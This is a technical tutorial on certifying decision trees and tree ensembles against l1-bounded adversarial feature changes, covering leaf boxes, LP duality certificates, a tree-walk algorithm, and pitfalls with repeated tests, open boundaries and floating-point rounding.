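# Certifying decision trees against l1-bounded feature changes with linear programming

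## Decision trees, bounded feature changes and what a certificate says

A decision tree is a classifier that assigns a label to an input through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The input is a list of numbers called features. For a loan application, these might include the applicant's income, the sum requested and the years spent in the current job. Each test compares one feature with a fixed number, the threshold, and the outcome determines which test comes next. After the last test, the input reaches a leaf, which holds its label. Learning algorithms choose the tests using labelled examples. The tree is a step function, so the label is constant within regions of inputs and changes at some of the borders between them.

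Because of those flips, a small change to an input can have a large effect or none, and test accuracy does not show which. Certifying a tree at an input means proving that no change within a stated limit alters the label the tree assigns to it. The limit here is the l1 budget ε, the largest allowed sum of absolute changes over all features of one input.

Tree models remain common on tabular data, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) singles out the financial sector. Some of the people whose data go into such models have reasons to tamper with them, such as phishers trying to get past a filter. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, trained three tree ensembles and a logistic regression on websites with 30 features each. The tree ensembles labelled between 95% and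 96.5% of held-out sites correctly. They then gave an effort score to every edit that a phisher could make to a feature, with one unit standing for a change that takes no more than a day, and computed the lowest total score that would pass a detected site off as legitimate. The median total was 2 for every model, mostly through three features that take little effort to alter. Because the total is a sum over features, it resembles an l1 budget. A defender who wants to promise that no disguise below some total will work needs a proof, because testing some disguises doesn't rule out the others.

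The question arises even when nobody is cheating. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, trained a tree model to estimate whether a breast mass is malignant. With all other features fixed, the estimated likelihood dropped sharply and then shot up again as one cell-shape feature rose through a tiny range. Three oncologists independently confirmed this as an anomaly. An ordinary measurement error could move a patient's record across such a range.

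### Leaves as boxes

A tree with two features and three tests is enough to work through most of the theory by hand. The root tests x1 ≤ 0.5. If that is true, the tree next tests x2 ≤ 0.6; otherwise, it tests x2 ≤ 0.3. Both of these tests lead to class 0 if true and class 1 if false. The input to certify is (0.3, 0.2), which gets class 0 because 0.3 ≤ 0.5 and 0.2 ≤ 0.6.

Each leaf corresponds to a box, the set of inputs that reach that leaf. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes these boxes by walking down from the root, where every feature may take any value. Each test then shortens only the interval of the feature it uses. The "true" branch keeps the part up to the threshold, and the "false" branch keeps the part above it. For the example tree, this gives four leaf boxes.

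| Leaf | x1 | x2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 0.5 | up to 0.6 | 0 |
| B | up to 0.5 | above 0.6 | 1 |
| C | above 0.5 | up to 0.3 | 0 |
| D | above 0.5 | above 0.3 | 1 |

Every input lies in exactly one box. The input (0.3, 0.2) lies in A, and the leaves that threaten its label are B and D, the other-label leaves. C does no harm, since a move into it crosses a border but keeps class 0. (Boxes need tests on single features. An oblique split, a test on a weighted sum of several features, cuts along a slanted line.)

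A point with x1 exactly 0.5 passes the root test, so it belongs to box A or B. Boxes C and D contain only points with x1 above 0.5. These values can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, so there is no smallest value of x1 that fails the root test. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) handles this by adding a very small positive amount whenever a move has to cross such an edge.

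### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose someone raises x1 by 0.3 and x2 by 0.2. The input moves from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), which lies in D, and the label flips. The size of this change depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of changes into one number.

| Norm | Rule | Size of the change (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.5 |
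| l2 | square root of the sum of squares | about 0.36 |
| l∞ | largest absolute change | 0.3 |

An attacker's best feature changes depend on the norm being minimised. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) describes the usual pattern. Minimising l0 favours changing a few features by any amount, while l1 also favours few features but limits the size of the changes. Minimising l2 allows the changes to be more spread out, and l∞ spreads small changes evenly over all features.

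Most published work on trees uses l∞, largely because it is easier. Under l∞, each feature can change by up to ε regardless of the others, which suits a model in which each test uses one feature. Under l1, the absolute changes across all features must sum to at most ε, so a larger change to x1 leaves less room to change x2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) were the first to treat this coupling systematically for tree models, in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*. They point out that a model robust under l∞ can still be vulnerable under other norms.

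Results in one norm do carry over to another, but at very unequal rates. The set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input is the ball of size ε. With two features the l∞ ball is a square and the l1 ball is a diamond inside it, touching the square at the middle of each side. The general reason is a pair of inequalities for a change δ in d features:

largest |δi| ≤ sum of all |δi| ≤ d × largest |δi|

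By the left inequality, a change with l1 size at most ε also has l∞ size at most ε, so an l∞ certificate at ε is also an l1 certificate at ε. By the right inequality, the l1 size can be as large as d times the l∞ size, which happens when every feature moves by the same amount. An l1 certificate at ε therefore covers l∞ changes only up to ε/d.

In the example, the square that reaches 0.2 in each direction from (0.3, 0.2) runs from 0.1 to 0.5 in x1 and from 0 to 0.4 in x2. All of it lies in leaf A, so the point has an l∞ certificate at 0.2 and therefore also an l1 certificate at 0.2. An l1 certificate at 0.3, however, would guarantee only 0.15 in l∞. This loss grows with the number of features, d. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, and an l1 certificate at 1 guarantees only about 0.0013 in l∞.

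When the l1 budget lies between the l∞ budget and d times that budget, neither ball contains the other. The two guarantees then cover different changes, so calling a model robust means little unless the norm is stated. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1*, checked this on normally trained neural networks and found that, for the ball sizes they used, none of the label-changing inputs from l1 attacks lay in the l∞ ball, and none from l∞ attacks lay in the l1 ball.

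If every feature must stay between 0 and 1, altering t features moves the input by at most t in l1 distance, so an l1 certificate at t also covers any l0 change of t features. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) describes the l1 ball as the tightest convex lp ball around the set of such changes. But a certificate this large is hard to obtain. The example tree changes its label well before the l1 budget reaches 1, so it has no such certificate even for t = 1.

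All of these norms treat a unit of change as equally costly in every feature and in both directions. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), which uses Twitter spam detection as its case study, argues that attackers' real costs are far from uniform. Researchers usually put the features on a common scale, which makes the units comparable but doesn't account for differences in cost.

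### Radius, certificate and attack

The robustness radius of a model at an input is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the sizes of all changes that alter the model's label there. There may be no smallest such change, because the boxes have open edges. A certificate at ε proves that no change of size up to ε alters the label, so the radius is at least ε. An attack is a search for a change that alters the label. If it finds one, the radius is at most the size of that change.

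For the example both bounds are already at hand. The square in leaf A gives an l1 certificate at 0.2, and the move to (0.6, 0.4) is a successful attack of l1 size 0.5. The radius itself, which comes to 0.3, lies between them:

```
0        0.1       0.2       0.3       0.4       0.5
|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|
                    ^         ^                   ^
               certificate  radius              attack
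```

Further work on the attack or the certificate narrows the gap. For example, a move to (0.51, 0.31) also flips the label and has an l1 size of 0.32, so the attack marker shifts far to the left. However, the marker cannot move left of the radius, which is also the upper limit for any valid certificate.

A failed attack gives no bound on the smallest change that alters the prediction. This matters in practice for tree models because many attacks work by estimating slopes. They change a feature slightly, observe the output and move in the direction that looks promising. At (0.3, 0.2), changing either feature by 0.01 leaves the output exactly the same, so the estimated slope is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that this happened to ZOO, an attack of this type, on a model built with XGBoost, a popular program for training collections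 of trees. Accuracy under attack barely fell as the allowed change grew, which the paper attributes to the flat leaves rather than to robustness.

A verifier is a procedure that issues certificates. It is sound if it certifies only inputs whose label cannot change within the budget, and complete if it certifies all such inputs. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that certifies nothing is sound. A verifier for l1 budgets that checks whether the whole l∞ ball keeps its label is also sound, because that ball contains the l1 ball of the same radius, but it is incomplete. At ε = 0.25, the square around (0.3, 0.2) reaches into leaf D, for instance at (0.55, 0.45), so the verifier does not certify the input, although no l1 change of that size can flip its label. When an incomplete verifier does not certify an input, it therefore remains unknown whether the label can change within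 the budget.

Researchers summarize a model's robustness over a test set by its verified error, the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that the verifier does not certify at the stated budget. Suppose a tree misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test inputs and a sound verifier certifies 850 of the remaining 950. The verified error is 15%. If an attack within the budget then changes the label of 60 of the 100 uncertified inputs, the robust test error, which is the true share of inputs that are misclassified or can be made so, lies between 11% and 15%. As Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) note in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, attacks bound the robust test error from below and proofs bound it from above. With a complete verifier, the verified error equals the robust test error.

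The verified error includes misclassified inputs because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Calzavara and colleagues note that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but useless.

### Ensembles and stumps

Single trees are often too crude for hard tasks, so practitioners mostly use ensembles, which add the outputs of several trees. Each leaf holds a number instead of a label, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the sign of the total decides between two classes. If three trees output 0.6, −0.2 and −0.1, the total is 0.3 and the input gets the positive class. Gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses, adds trees one at a time, fitting each to improve on the sum so far. A random forest averages independently trained trees. Combining trees makes certification harder. Exact certification of ensembles is NP-complete,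 which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance.

A stump is a tree with a single test and two leaves, for example "−1 if x1 ≤ 0.5, otherwise +1". A single stump is a very weak classifier, but ensembles of stumps can be useful, and early face-detection systems relied on them for their speed. Theorists also use them as the simplest case in which several trees have to share one l1 budget.

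### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function of real variables under linear constraints. One example is to minimise 2u + 3v subject to u + v ≥ 3.5, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0. The minimum is 7, at u = 3.5 and v = 0. No smaller value is possible, because doubling the first constraint gives 2u + 2v ≥ 7, and 2u + 3v is at least 2u + 2v since v ≥ 0. Every LP with an optimal solution has a proof of this kind, a weighted combination of its constraints, and solvers find it along with the solution. The l1 norm suits this method because linear constraints can express both a sum of absolute values and the sides of a leaf box.

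If u must also be a whole number, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. This rules out the old solution, and the minimum rises to 7.5, at u = 3 and v = 0.5, while u = 4 gives 8. To establish this, a solver typically splits the problem into two cases, u ≤ 3 and u ≥ 4, and solves an LP in each. Every further whole-number variable can double the number of cases, so the running time may grow exponentially. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the smallest label-changing move against an ensemble as a MILP, with a variable for each test that equals 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Dropping the whole-number requirement from a MILP gives its LP relaxation, which in the small example is the first problem, with its minimum of 7. The relaxation allows every solution the MILP allows, so its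 minimum is never higher than the MILP's. When the MILP's minimum is a robustness radius, the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on that radius, and hence a certificate.

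## The shortest l1 move to a leaf, and the radius of a single tree

A tree changes an input's label only if the input moves into a leaf with a different label. The robustness radius is therefore the distance to the nearest such leaf, which a verifier can find by computing the shortest move into each one and taking the minimum. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) uses this decomposition for every classifier that divides the input space into flat-sided regions and gives each region one label. A tree with L leaves and depth D has L such regions, each defined by at most D constraints.

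Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) use the same search to explain decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*. For a rejected loan applicant, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. Finding it is mathematically the same problem as finding an attacker's best move. The problem looks difficult over the whole input space because the tree's output jumps and has no useful gradient. Inside one leaf, however, the label is constant, so the problem reduces to finding the distance from a point to a convex set (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points), which a linear program can compute.

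### The linear program for one leaf

Let x be the input to certify and z the point it moves to. The l1 size of the move is |z1 − x1| + … + |zd − xd|. An absolute value is not a linear function, since its graph has a kink at zero, so the standard approach adds one extra variable ti for each feature:

```
minimise    t1 + t2 + … + td
subject to  −ti ≤ zi − xi ≤ ti    for every feature i
            z in the closed leaf box
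```

The closed leaf box is the leaf box together with all its edges. The two inequalities for feature i hold exactly when ti is at least |zi − xi|. Any excess would add to the sum, so ti equals |zi − xi| at the minimum. This works only because the program minimises the sum, since the ti could grow without limit if it searched for the longest move instead.

For the example tree, the input (0.3, 0.2) and leaf D, where x1 is above 0.5 and x2 above 0.3, the program is:

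```
minimise    t1 + t2
subject to  −t1 ≤ z1 − 0.3 ≤ t1
            −t2 ≤ z2 − 0.2 ≤ t2
            z1 ≥ 0.5,  z2 ≥ 0.3
```

The solution is z = (0.5, 0.3) with t = (0.2, 0.1), and the minimum is 0.3.

A leaf with m constraints on d features gives an LP with 2d variables and m + 2d constraints, counting each two-sided inequality as two. For a tree of depth 10 on images of 784 pixels, that makes 1,568 variables and at most 1,578 constraints, a routine size for a modern solver. Most of the variables are unnecessary, because the path to the leaf tests at most 10 pixels and any shortest move leaves the other 774 or more unchanged.

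### A proof anyone can check

The solver's point z shows that leaf D is at most 0.3 away, and adding two differences confirms this. A certificate must show that no point of the leaf is closer, which a weighted combination of the constraints can prove. Finding the best weights is itself an LP, called the dual.

Write the leaf as the set of all z with Az ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, holds one constraint. The dual of the leaf LP is then:

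```
maximise    λ·(Ax − b)
subject to  λ ≥ 0
            every entry of Aᵀλ between −1 and 1
```

The vector λ has one multiplier for each constraint of the leaf. Each entry of Ax − b is the amount by which the input x violates the corresponding constraint, and is negative if x satisfies it strictly. The vector Aᵀλ has one entry per feature, which is the feature's coefficient in the sum of the constraints, each scaled by its multiplier.

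The dual follows from the LP in a few lines. Attach non-negative multipliers λ to the constraints Az ≤ b, p to z − x ≤ t and q to x − z ≤ t. For every z and t that satisfy the constraints,

t1 + … + td ≥ t1 + … + td + λ·(Az − b) + p·(z − x − t) + q·(x − z − t)

because each added term is zero or negative. The right-hand side gives a useful lower bound only if z and t cancel out of it, since otherwise some choice of them would push it down without limit. For t to cancel, pi + qi must equal 1 for every feature. For z to cancel, Aᵀλ must equal q − p. As pi and qi are non-negative and sum to 1, their difference can take any value between −1 and 1 and no other, which gives the condition on Aᵀλ. The terms left over are (q − p)·x − λ·b, and this equals λ·(Ax − b).

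Checking a given λ doesn't require following that derivation. If λ meets the two conditions and z is any point of the leaf, then

λ·(Ax − b) ≤ λ·(Ax − Az) = (Aᵀλ)·(x − z) ≤ |x1 − z1| + … + |xd − zd|

The first step uses Az ≤ b and λ ≥ 0, and the last uses the fact that no feature's weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. So the leaf is at least λ·(Ax − b) away from x for every λ that meets the conditions, however λ was found.

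For leaf D, the constraints in this form are −z1 ≤ −0.5 and −z2 ≤ −0.3. The input violates them by 0.2 and 0.1, so Ax − b = (0.2, 0.1). Setting λ = (1, 1) gives Aᵀλ = (−1, −1), which is within range. The resulting lower bound on the l1 size of any move into D is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. This bound holds because the two features of any point in D sum to at least 0.8, the input's features sum to 0.5, and a change of l1 size s can raise the sum by at most s.

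Leaf B has the constraints z1 ≤ 0.5 and −z2 ≤ −0.6. The input satisfies the first with 0.2 to spare and violates the second by 0.4, so Ax − b = (−0.2, 0.4). Choosing λ = (0, 1) gives 0.4, the exact distance. Choosing λ = (1, 1) also meets the conditions but gives 0.2, a valid but weaker lower bound.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best λ gives a bound equal to the LP's minimum whenever the closed leaf contains a point. If the closed leaf is empty, the dual is unbounded. Suppose a path first requires x1 ≤ 0.5 and then x1 > 0.7. Giving both constraints the multiplier c makes the feature weights cancel, and the bound becomes 0.2c for every input. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite move reaches the leaf.

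A certificate for the whole tree is then a list with one λ for each other-label leaf. The person checking it reads the leaves and their constraints from the tree, confirms that the list covers every other-label leaf, and does some multiplication. A faulty solver can't cause a false certificate, because the checker rejects any λ that fails either of the two conditions, and any λ that passes both gives a true bound.

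Multipliers that narrowly violate the constraints can be repaired. If a solver returned (1.2, 1) for leaf D, the weight of x1 would be −1.2, outside the permitted range. Dividing both multipliers by 1.2 fixes this and gives a valid bound of 0.34/1.2, or about 0.283, which is less than 0.3 but enough for a budget of 0.25. Rounding also often produces slightly negative multipliers, which can be set to zero before the division.

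The condition on Aᵀλ is specific to the l1 norm. Under l∞, the absolute values of the entries of Aᵀλ must sum to at most 1, because all features can move by the full budget at once. For leaf D, the vector (1, 1) violates this condition, and the best choice is (1, 0), which gives the l∞ distance of 0.2.

### Why a box needs no solver

Each side of a leaf box constrains one feature, and the l1 size is a sum with one term per feature. Nothing links the features, so the LP splits into d separate problems, each of which asks for the shortest move of a single number xi into an interval from li to ri. The answer is obvious. If xi lies in the interval, it stays. If it lies below, it moves up to li, and if it lies above, it moves down to ri. This is Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write the same rule as the median of xi, li and ri. The cost for the feature, its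 gap, is

gap = max(li − xi, 0, xi − ri)

and the l1 distance to the closed box is the sum of the gaps. The dual solution needs no solver either: it puts a multiplier of 1 on the bound that xi violates and 0 on everything else. If the path tests a feature several times, the 1 goes on the tightest violated bound.

| Other-label leaf | Nearest point of the closed box | Change | l1 distance | l∞ distance | λ for l1 |
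|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0.3, 0.6) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0, 1) |
| D | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | (1, 1) |

The tree's radius at (0.3, 0.2) is thus 0.3 in l1 and 0.2 in l∞.

Moving each feature to the nearest end of its interval makes each change as small as possible, so the resulting point is a nearest point of the box under every norm in the table of the previous section. The choice of leaf can still depend on the norm. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state, as a corollary, that l1 and squared l2 give the same solution for a tree with single-feature tests, but this is true only within a leaf. For the same tree and the input (0.1, 0.1), leaf B requires the change (0, 0.5) and leaf D the change (0.4, 0.2). B is nearer in l1, where the distances are 0.5 and 0.6. D is nearer in l2, where they are 0.5 and about 0.45, and in l∞, where they are 0.5 and 0.4. A program that finds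 the nearest leaf under l∞ and then measures the l1 distance to it would report 0.6 as the radius, although a change just over 0.5 flips the label.

Many practical restrictions limit a single feature. For example, a pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and an applicant's age cannot fall. A verifier can apply such restrictions by cutting every leaf box down to the permitted range, which leaves either a smaller box or an empty one that can be discarded. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) does this once in advance, which also speeds up the later search. In the example, if x1 could never exceed 0.5, leaves C and D would disappear and the l1 radius at (0.3, 0.2) would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. If a rule ties several features together, or the tree tests weighted sums, the problem no longer separates into single features and a solver is needed again.

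### One pass through the tree

The simplest algorithm for a whole tree computes all the leaf boxes once and stores them. Given an input, it sums the gaps for each leaf with a different label and takes the smallest total. This takes O(nd) time per input for n leaves and d features. The bound is the same whether n counts leaves or all nodes, because a binary tree with n leaves has n − 1 tests. Storing the boxes suits a tree that must answer many queries. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* keeps the lower and upper ends of the boxes in two large arrays and searches them in bulk, without using the tree structure.

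This scheme computes 784,000 gaps per input for a tree with 1,000 leaves and 784 features, and nearly all of them are zero. Chen and colleagues instead walk through the tree once, keeping one box and updating the distance at each test. Their version is for l∞ and keeps the largest gap seen so far. Calzavara and colleagues extend it to other norms, including l1. Each test changes only one interval, so each update takes constant time and the whole walk takes O(n) time, regardless of the number of features. For the tree with 1,000 leaves, the walk visits at most 1,999 nodes.

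The l1 version, with an early exit for branches that cost too much, looks like this:

```
gap(a, l, r) = max(l − a, 0, a − r)

limit = ε                (or infinity, to find the radius itself)
nearest = none
box[i] = (−∞, ∞)         for every feature i

visit(node, cost):
    if cost > limit: return
    if node is a leaf:
        if its label differs from the label of x:
            limit = cost;  nearest = node
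        return
    f, v = feature and threshold tested at node
    l, r = box[f]
    base = cost − gap(x[f], l, r)
    if l < v:
        box[f] = (l, min(r, v))
        visit(true child, base + gap(x[f], l, min(r, v)))
    if v < r:
        box[f] = (max(l, v), r)
        visit(false child, base + gap(x[f], max(l, v), r))
    box[f] = (l, r)

visit(root, 0)
```

If `nearest` is still empty at the end, no other-label leaf lies within the budget and the input has its certificate. Otherwise `limit` holds the distance to the nearest one. (The printed pseudo-code of Chen and colleagues starts the running minimum at 0, where it would stay for ever. It has to start at infinity.)

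With a budget of 0.25, the walk through the example tree can take the true side of the root without any change, since x1 = 0.3 already satisfies x1 ≤ 0.5. Leaf A has the original label, and leaf B would require a change of 0.4, which exceeds the budget. The false side of the root requires a change of 0.2. Leaf C requires no further change but has the original label, and leaf D requires 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which also exceeds the budget. The input is therefore certified at 0.25, a budget at which the check with the l∞ square failed. With a budget of 0.15, the walk would skip the whole false side at the root.

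Dropping a branch this way is safe because the intervals only shrink on the way down, so the l1 distance can never decrease. For models with too many regions to search, Yang and colleagues examine only the regions that contain nearby training points with another label. This may miss the nearest region, so the search finds an attack, but not necessarily the smallest one. A single tree doesn't need this shortcut. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada reported in 2021 that their exact search usually took milliseconds, and that an earlier method was not optimal for one tree, although its designers had claimed it was.

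Work on verifying single trees is somewhat older than these algorithms. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to imitate neural networks that control simple systems, including one that plays the video game Pong, because trees are easier to verify. Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played Pong perfectly, and they found verification to be orders of magnitude more scalable than methods for neural networks. According to Wang and colleagues, that work considered only l∞ changes.

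### Paths that test a feature twice

The line in the pseudo-code that subtracts the old gap before adding the new one is easy to leave out, but it is needed when a path tests the same feature more than once. Suppose a path requires x1 to be above 0.5 and, further down, above 0.7, and then ends in a leaf with a different label. If an input has x1 = 0.3, raising x1 by 0.4 satisfies both tests. The walk adds 0.2 at the first test, then subtracts that 0.2 and adds 0.4 at the second, for a total of 0.4. Without the subtraction, the total would be 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

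This error makes the verifier unsound. At a budget of 0.5, it would certify the input because the computed distance of 0.6 exceeds the budget, even though raising x1 by 0.41 changes the label. The error grows with the number of repeated tests. With thresholds at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, simple addition gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for a move that still needs only 0.4.

Anyone who adapts l∞ code to l1 is likely to count repeated tests of the same feature twice. Under l∞ the walk keeps a maximum, so two tests that require moves of 0.2 and 0.4 in one feature correctly give 0.4. Replacing the maximum with a sum gives 0.6, but the error doesn't show up on trees that use each feature only once per path. Wang and colleagues use a simple formula of this kind when they train trees, deducting from the budget for each threshold that the input has to cross. This works because they allow each feature only once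 on any path. Ordinary learning algorithms have no such rule, so a verifier for arbitrary trees needs to subtract a feature's earlier move before adding the new one, as in the update rule of Calzavara and colleagues.

Underestimating the distance is less serious. If a programmer forgot to replace the maximum, the walk would return the l∞ distance, which is never larger than the l1 distance. The verifier would stay sound but fail to certify some inputs that are in fact robust.

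### Budgets that end exactly on the boundary

The leaf LP uses closed boxes because a linear program cannot contain a strict inequality. The nearest point it finds for leaf D, (0.5, 0.3), therefore lies on D's open edges and belongs to leaf A. A move that changes the label must go slightly further, for example to (0.5 + η, 0.3 + η) for some small positive η, and its l1 length is then 0.3 + 2η. So 0.3 is an infimum here, whereas Yang and colleagues define the radius as a minimum. The closed box gives exactly this infimum as long as the leaf itself contains at least one point.

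The distinction matters only when the budget equals the radius. At (0.3, 0.2), every label-changing move is larger than 0.3, so the input can be certified at exactly 0.3. Compare the input (0.3, 0.7), which lies in leaf B and has class 1. Lowering x2 by 0.1 gives 0.6, which passes the test x2 ≤ 0.6, so the input moves to leaf A and its label changes. The radius here is 0.1, and since a move of exactly that size changes the label, the input can be certified for every budget below 0.1 but not for 0.1 itself.

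An input can lie on the boundary of its leaf. The point (0.5, 0.4) belongs to leaf A, but an arbitrarily small increase in x1 moves it into leaf D. Its radius is therefore 0, and it cannot be certified for any positive budget.

Wang and colleagues treat a leaf as reachable whenever the distance to its box is at most ε. For leaves like D, this is too cautious when the distance equals ε, so the verifier is sound but incomplete at that budget. The pseudo-code above behaves in the same way. Calzavara and colleagues add a small amount η at each open edge, which makes the computed distance to D 0.3 + 2η and gives the right answer at a budget of exactly 0.3. But this slightly overstates the distance, so the verifier can wrongly certify a budget if η is not tiny. With η = 0.001, the computed distance is 0.302, and the verifier would certify a budget of 0.301, although the move to (0.5004, 0.3004)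 has length only 0.3008 and flips the label.

An exact rule needs no η. A leaf at distance exactly ε blocks the certificate unless some feature of the input is at or below the open lower end of the leaf's interval for that feature. In that case, every point of the leaf is strictly more than ε away from the input. A verifier can store whether such a feature exists as a flag next to the distance. It must then check every leaf tied for the smallest distance, since one may contain its nearest point while another does not.

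The software determines which edges are open. Chen and colleagues send a value equal to the threshold to the left child, while Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada send it to the right. A verifier written for one convention gives wrong answers at ties if the tree uses the other. Ties are rare with finely measured features, but common when both the data and the budgets are round numbers.

Closing a box can also make an unreachable leaf appear reachable. If a path requires x1 ≤ 0.5 and later x1 > 0.5, no input reaches the leaf, but the closed interval from 0.5 to 0.5 contains a point. The pseudo-code of Chen and colleagues follows a branch when the lower end is at most the upper end, so it includes this leaf. The result is still sound because an extra leaf can only lower the computed radius. The strict comparisons in the version above exclude the leaf.

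A loan applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation exactly should end up clearly inside the approved region, but the smallest disturbance can push a point on the edge back out. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada therefore suggest shrinking each leaf by a small margin before searching it. Doing this for a certificate would be a mistake, because the shrunken leaf is farther away than the real one and the computed distance could exceed the radius. A lower bound requires leaves at least as large as the true ones.

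*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) replaces the tree's step function with a continuous one, which its optimisation method needs to converge. Predictions on leaf boundaries can then differ from those of the original tree, so a guarantee for the continuous model may not hold for the tree at those points.

### Rounding

The arithmetic so far has been exact, but computers store most decimals only approximately. In double precision, the usual format with about 16 significant digits, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Suppose the input is (0.1, 0.2) and a leaf with a different label contains all points with x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0. Setting both features to 0 moves the input an l1 distance of 0.3 and changes its label, so the input should not be certified for a budget of 0.3. A program that compares the computed sum with the budget would wrongly certify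 it, because the computed sum is slightly larger than 0.3.

The discrepancy is tiny, but a sound verifier must not overestimate the distance. This is easy to ensure for a plain sum of gaps. No gap is negative, so rounding errors stay small relative to the total. If the stored features and thresholds are treated as exact, the relative error with d features is at most about d × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, or roughly 10⁻¹³ for 784 features. Reducing every computed distance by one part in 10¹² more than covers this error.

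The walk through the tree needs a little more care because it repeatedly subtracts old gaps and adds new ones, so rounding errors accumulate along the path. These errors could make it drop a branch that is barely within the budget. A simple fix is to drop a branch only when it exceeds the budget by more than a small margin, and to sum the gaps afresh at each leaf with a different label that the walk reaches. The verifier can instead use exact fractions, since every double-precision number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two. For one tree, the extra time is modest.

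Exact fractions are also the natural way to check dual solutions. LP solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints, so the minimum they report may be slightly above the true one, and their λ may slightly violate the conditions. To get a bound that holds exactly for the stored numbers, one can set the negative entries of λ to zero, rescale it, and then evaluate λ·(Ax − b) in fractions.

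A verifier has to round features and thresholds exactly as the deployed program does, or its certificates apply to a slightly different tree. In single precision, a format with about seven significant digits, 0.3 becomes roughly 0.30000001. If the program running the example tree stores features in single precision and thresholds in double precision, the input (0.7, 0.3) fails the test x2 ≤ 0.3 and reaches leaf D (class 1), whereas on paper it belongs to leaf C (class 0).

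## When a solver is needed: oblique splits, linked features and unequal costs

The gap formula works only when the leaf is a box. An oblique split such as x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 1.5 restricts several features at once, and a leaf defined by such splits is a general polyhedron, whose flat sides can be at any angle. How far one feature has to move then depends on how far the others have moved.

Oblique trees are worth this trouble because they can be both small and accurate. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada train theirs with tree alternating optimisation, which starts from a complete tree and repeatedly refits one node at a time. They report accuracy close to that of the best classifiers, with far fewer leaves than ordinary trees. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles seldom contain oblique trees, partly because building them takes a lot of computation. So the oblique case mostly concerns single trees,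 which are the easiest to certify.

### One linear program per polyhedron

In this example, the input is again (0.3, 0.2), and an other-label leaf consists of all points with z1 + 2·z2 ≥ 1.5. The input's weighted sum is 0.7, so reaching the leaf requires adding 0.8. A unit of z2 adds twice as much as a unit of z1, so the smallest l1 move leaves z1 alone and raises z2 by 0.4. Likewise, for any single oblique test, the l1 distance is the shortfall divided by the largest absolute weight.

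Now let the path to the leaf also require z2 ≤ 0.5. The point (0.3, 0.6) no longer qualifies, and the leaf's linear program becomes:

```
minimise    t1 + t2
subject to  −t1 ≤ z1 − 0.3 ≤ t1
            −t2 ≤ z2 − 0.2 ≤ t2
            z1 + 2·z2 ≥ 1.5
            z2 ≤ 0.5
```

Here z2 can rise by only 0.3, which adds 0.6 to z1 + 2·z2, so z1 must rise by 0.2 to reach 1.5. The solution is (0.5, 0.5), at distance 0.5. To prove that no closer solution exists, we can write the two leaf constraints as −z1 − 2·z2 ≤ −1.5 and z2 ≤ 0.5. The input violates the first by 0.8 and satisfies the second with 0.3 to spare, so Ax − b = (0.8, −0.3). With λ = (1, 1), the feature weights Aᵀλ are (−1, −1), which the l1 condition allows, and the bound is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Adding the two constraints gives z1 + z2 ≥ 1, and the input's features sum to 0.5, so the total change must be at least 0.5.

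Shortcuts that avoid the solver can underestimate or overestimate the distance to a leaf. The smallest box around this leaf has z1 ≥ 0.5 and z2 ≤ 0.5, and applying the gap formula to that box gives 0.2, a valid but poor lower bound. Repairing the violated tests one after another is worse, because it can overestimate the distance. Suppose a leaf requires both z1 + 2·z2 ≥ 1.5 and 2·z1 + z2 ≥ 1.5. The smallest change that fixes the first test raises z2 by 0.4, and fixing the second then raises z1 by 0.15, for a total of 0.55. But the point (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both tests and is only 0.5 away, so a verifier that worked test by test would wrongly certify the input at a budget of 0.52.

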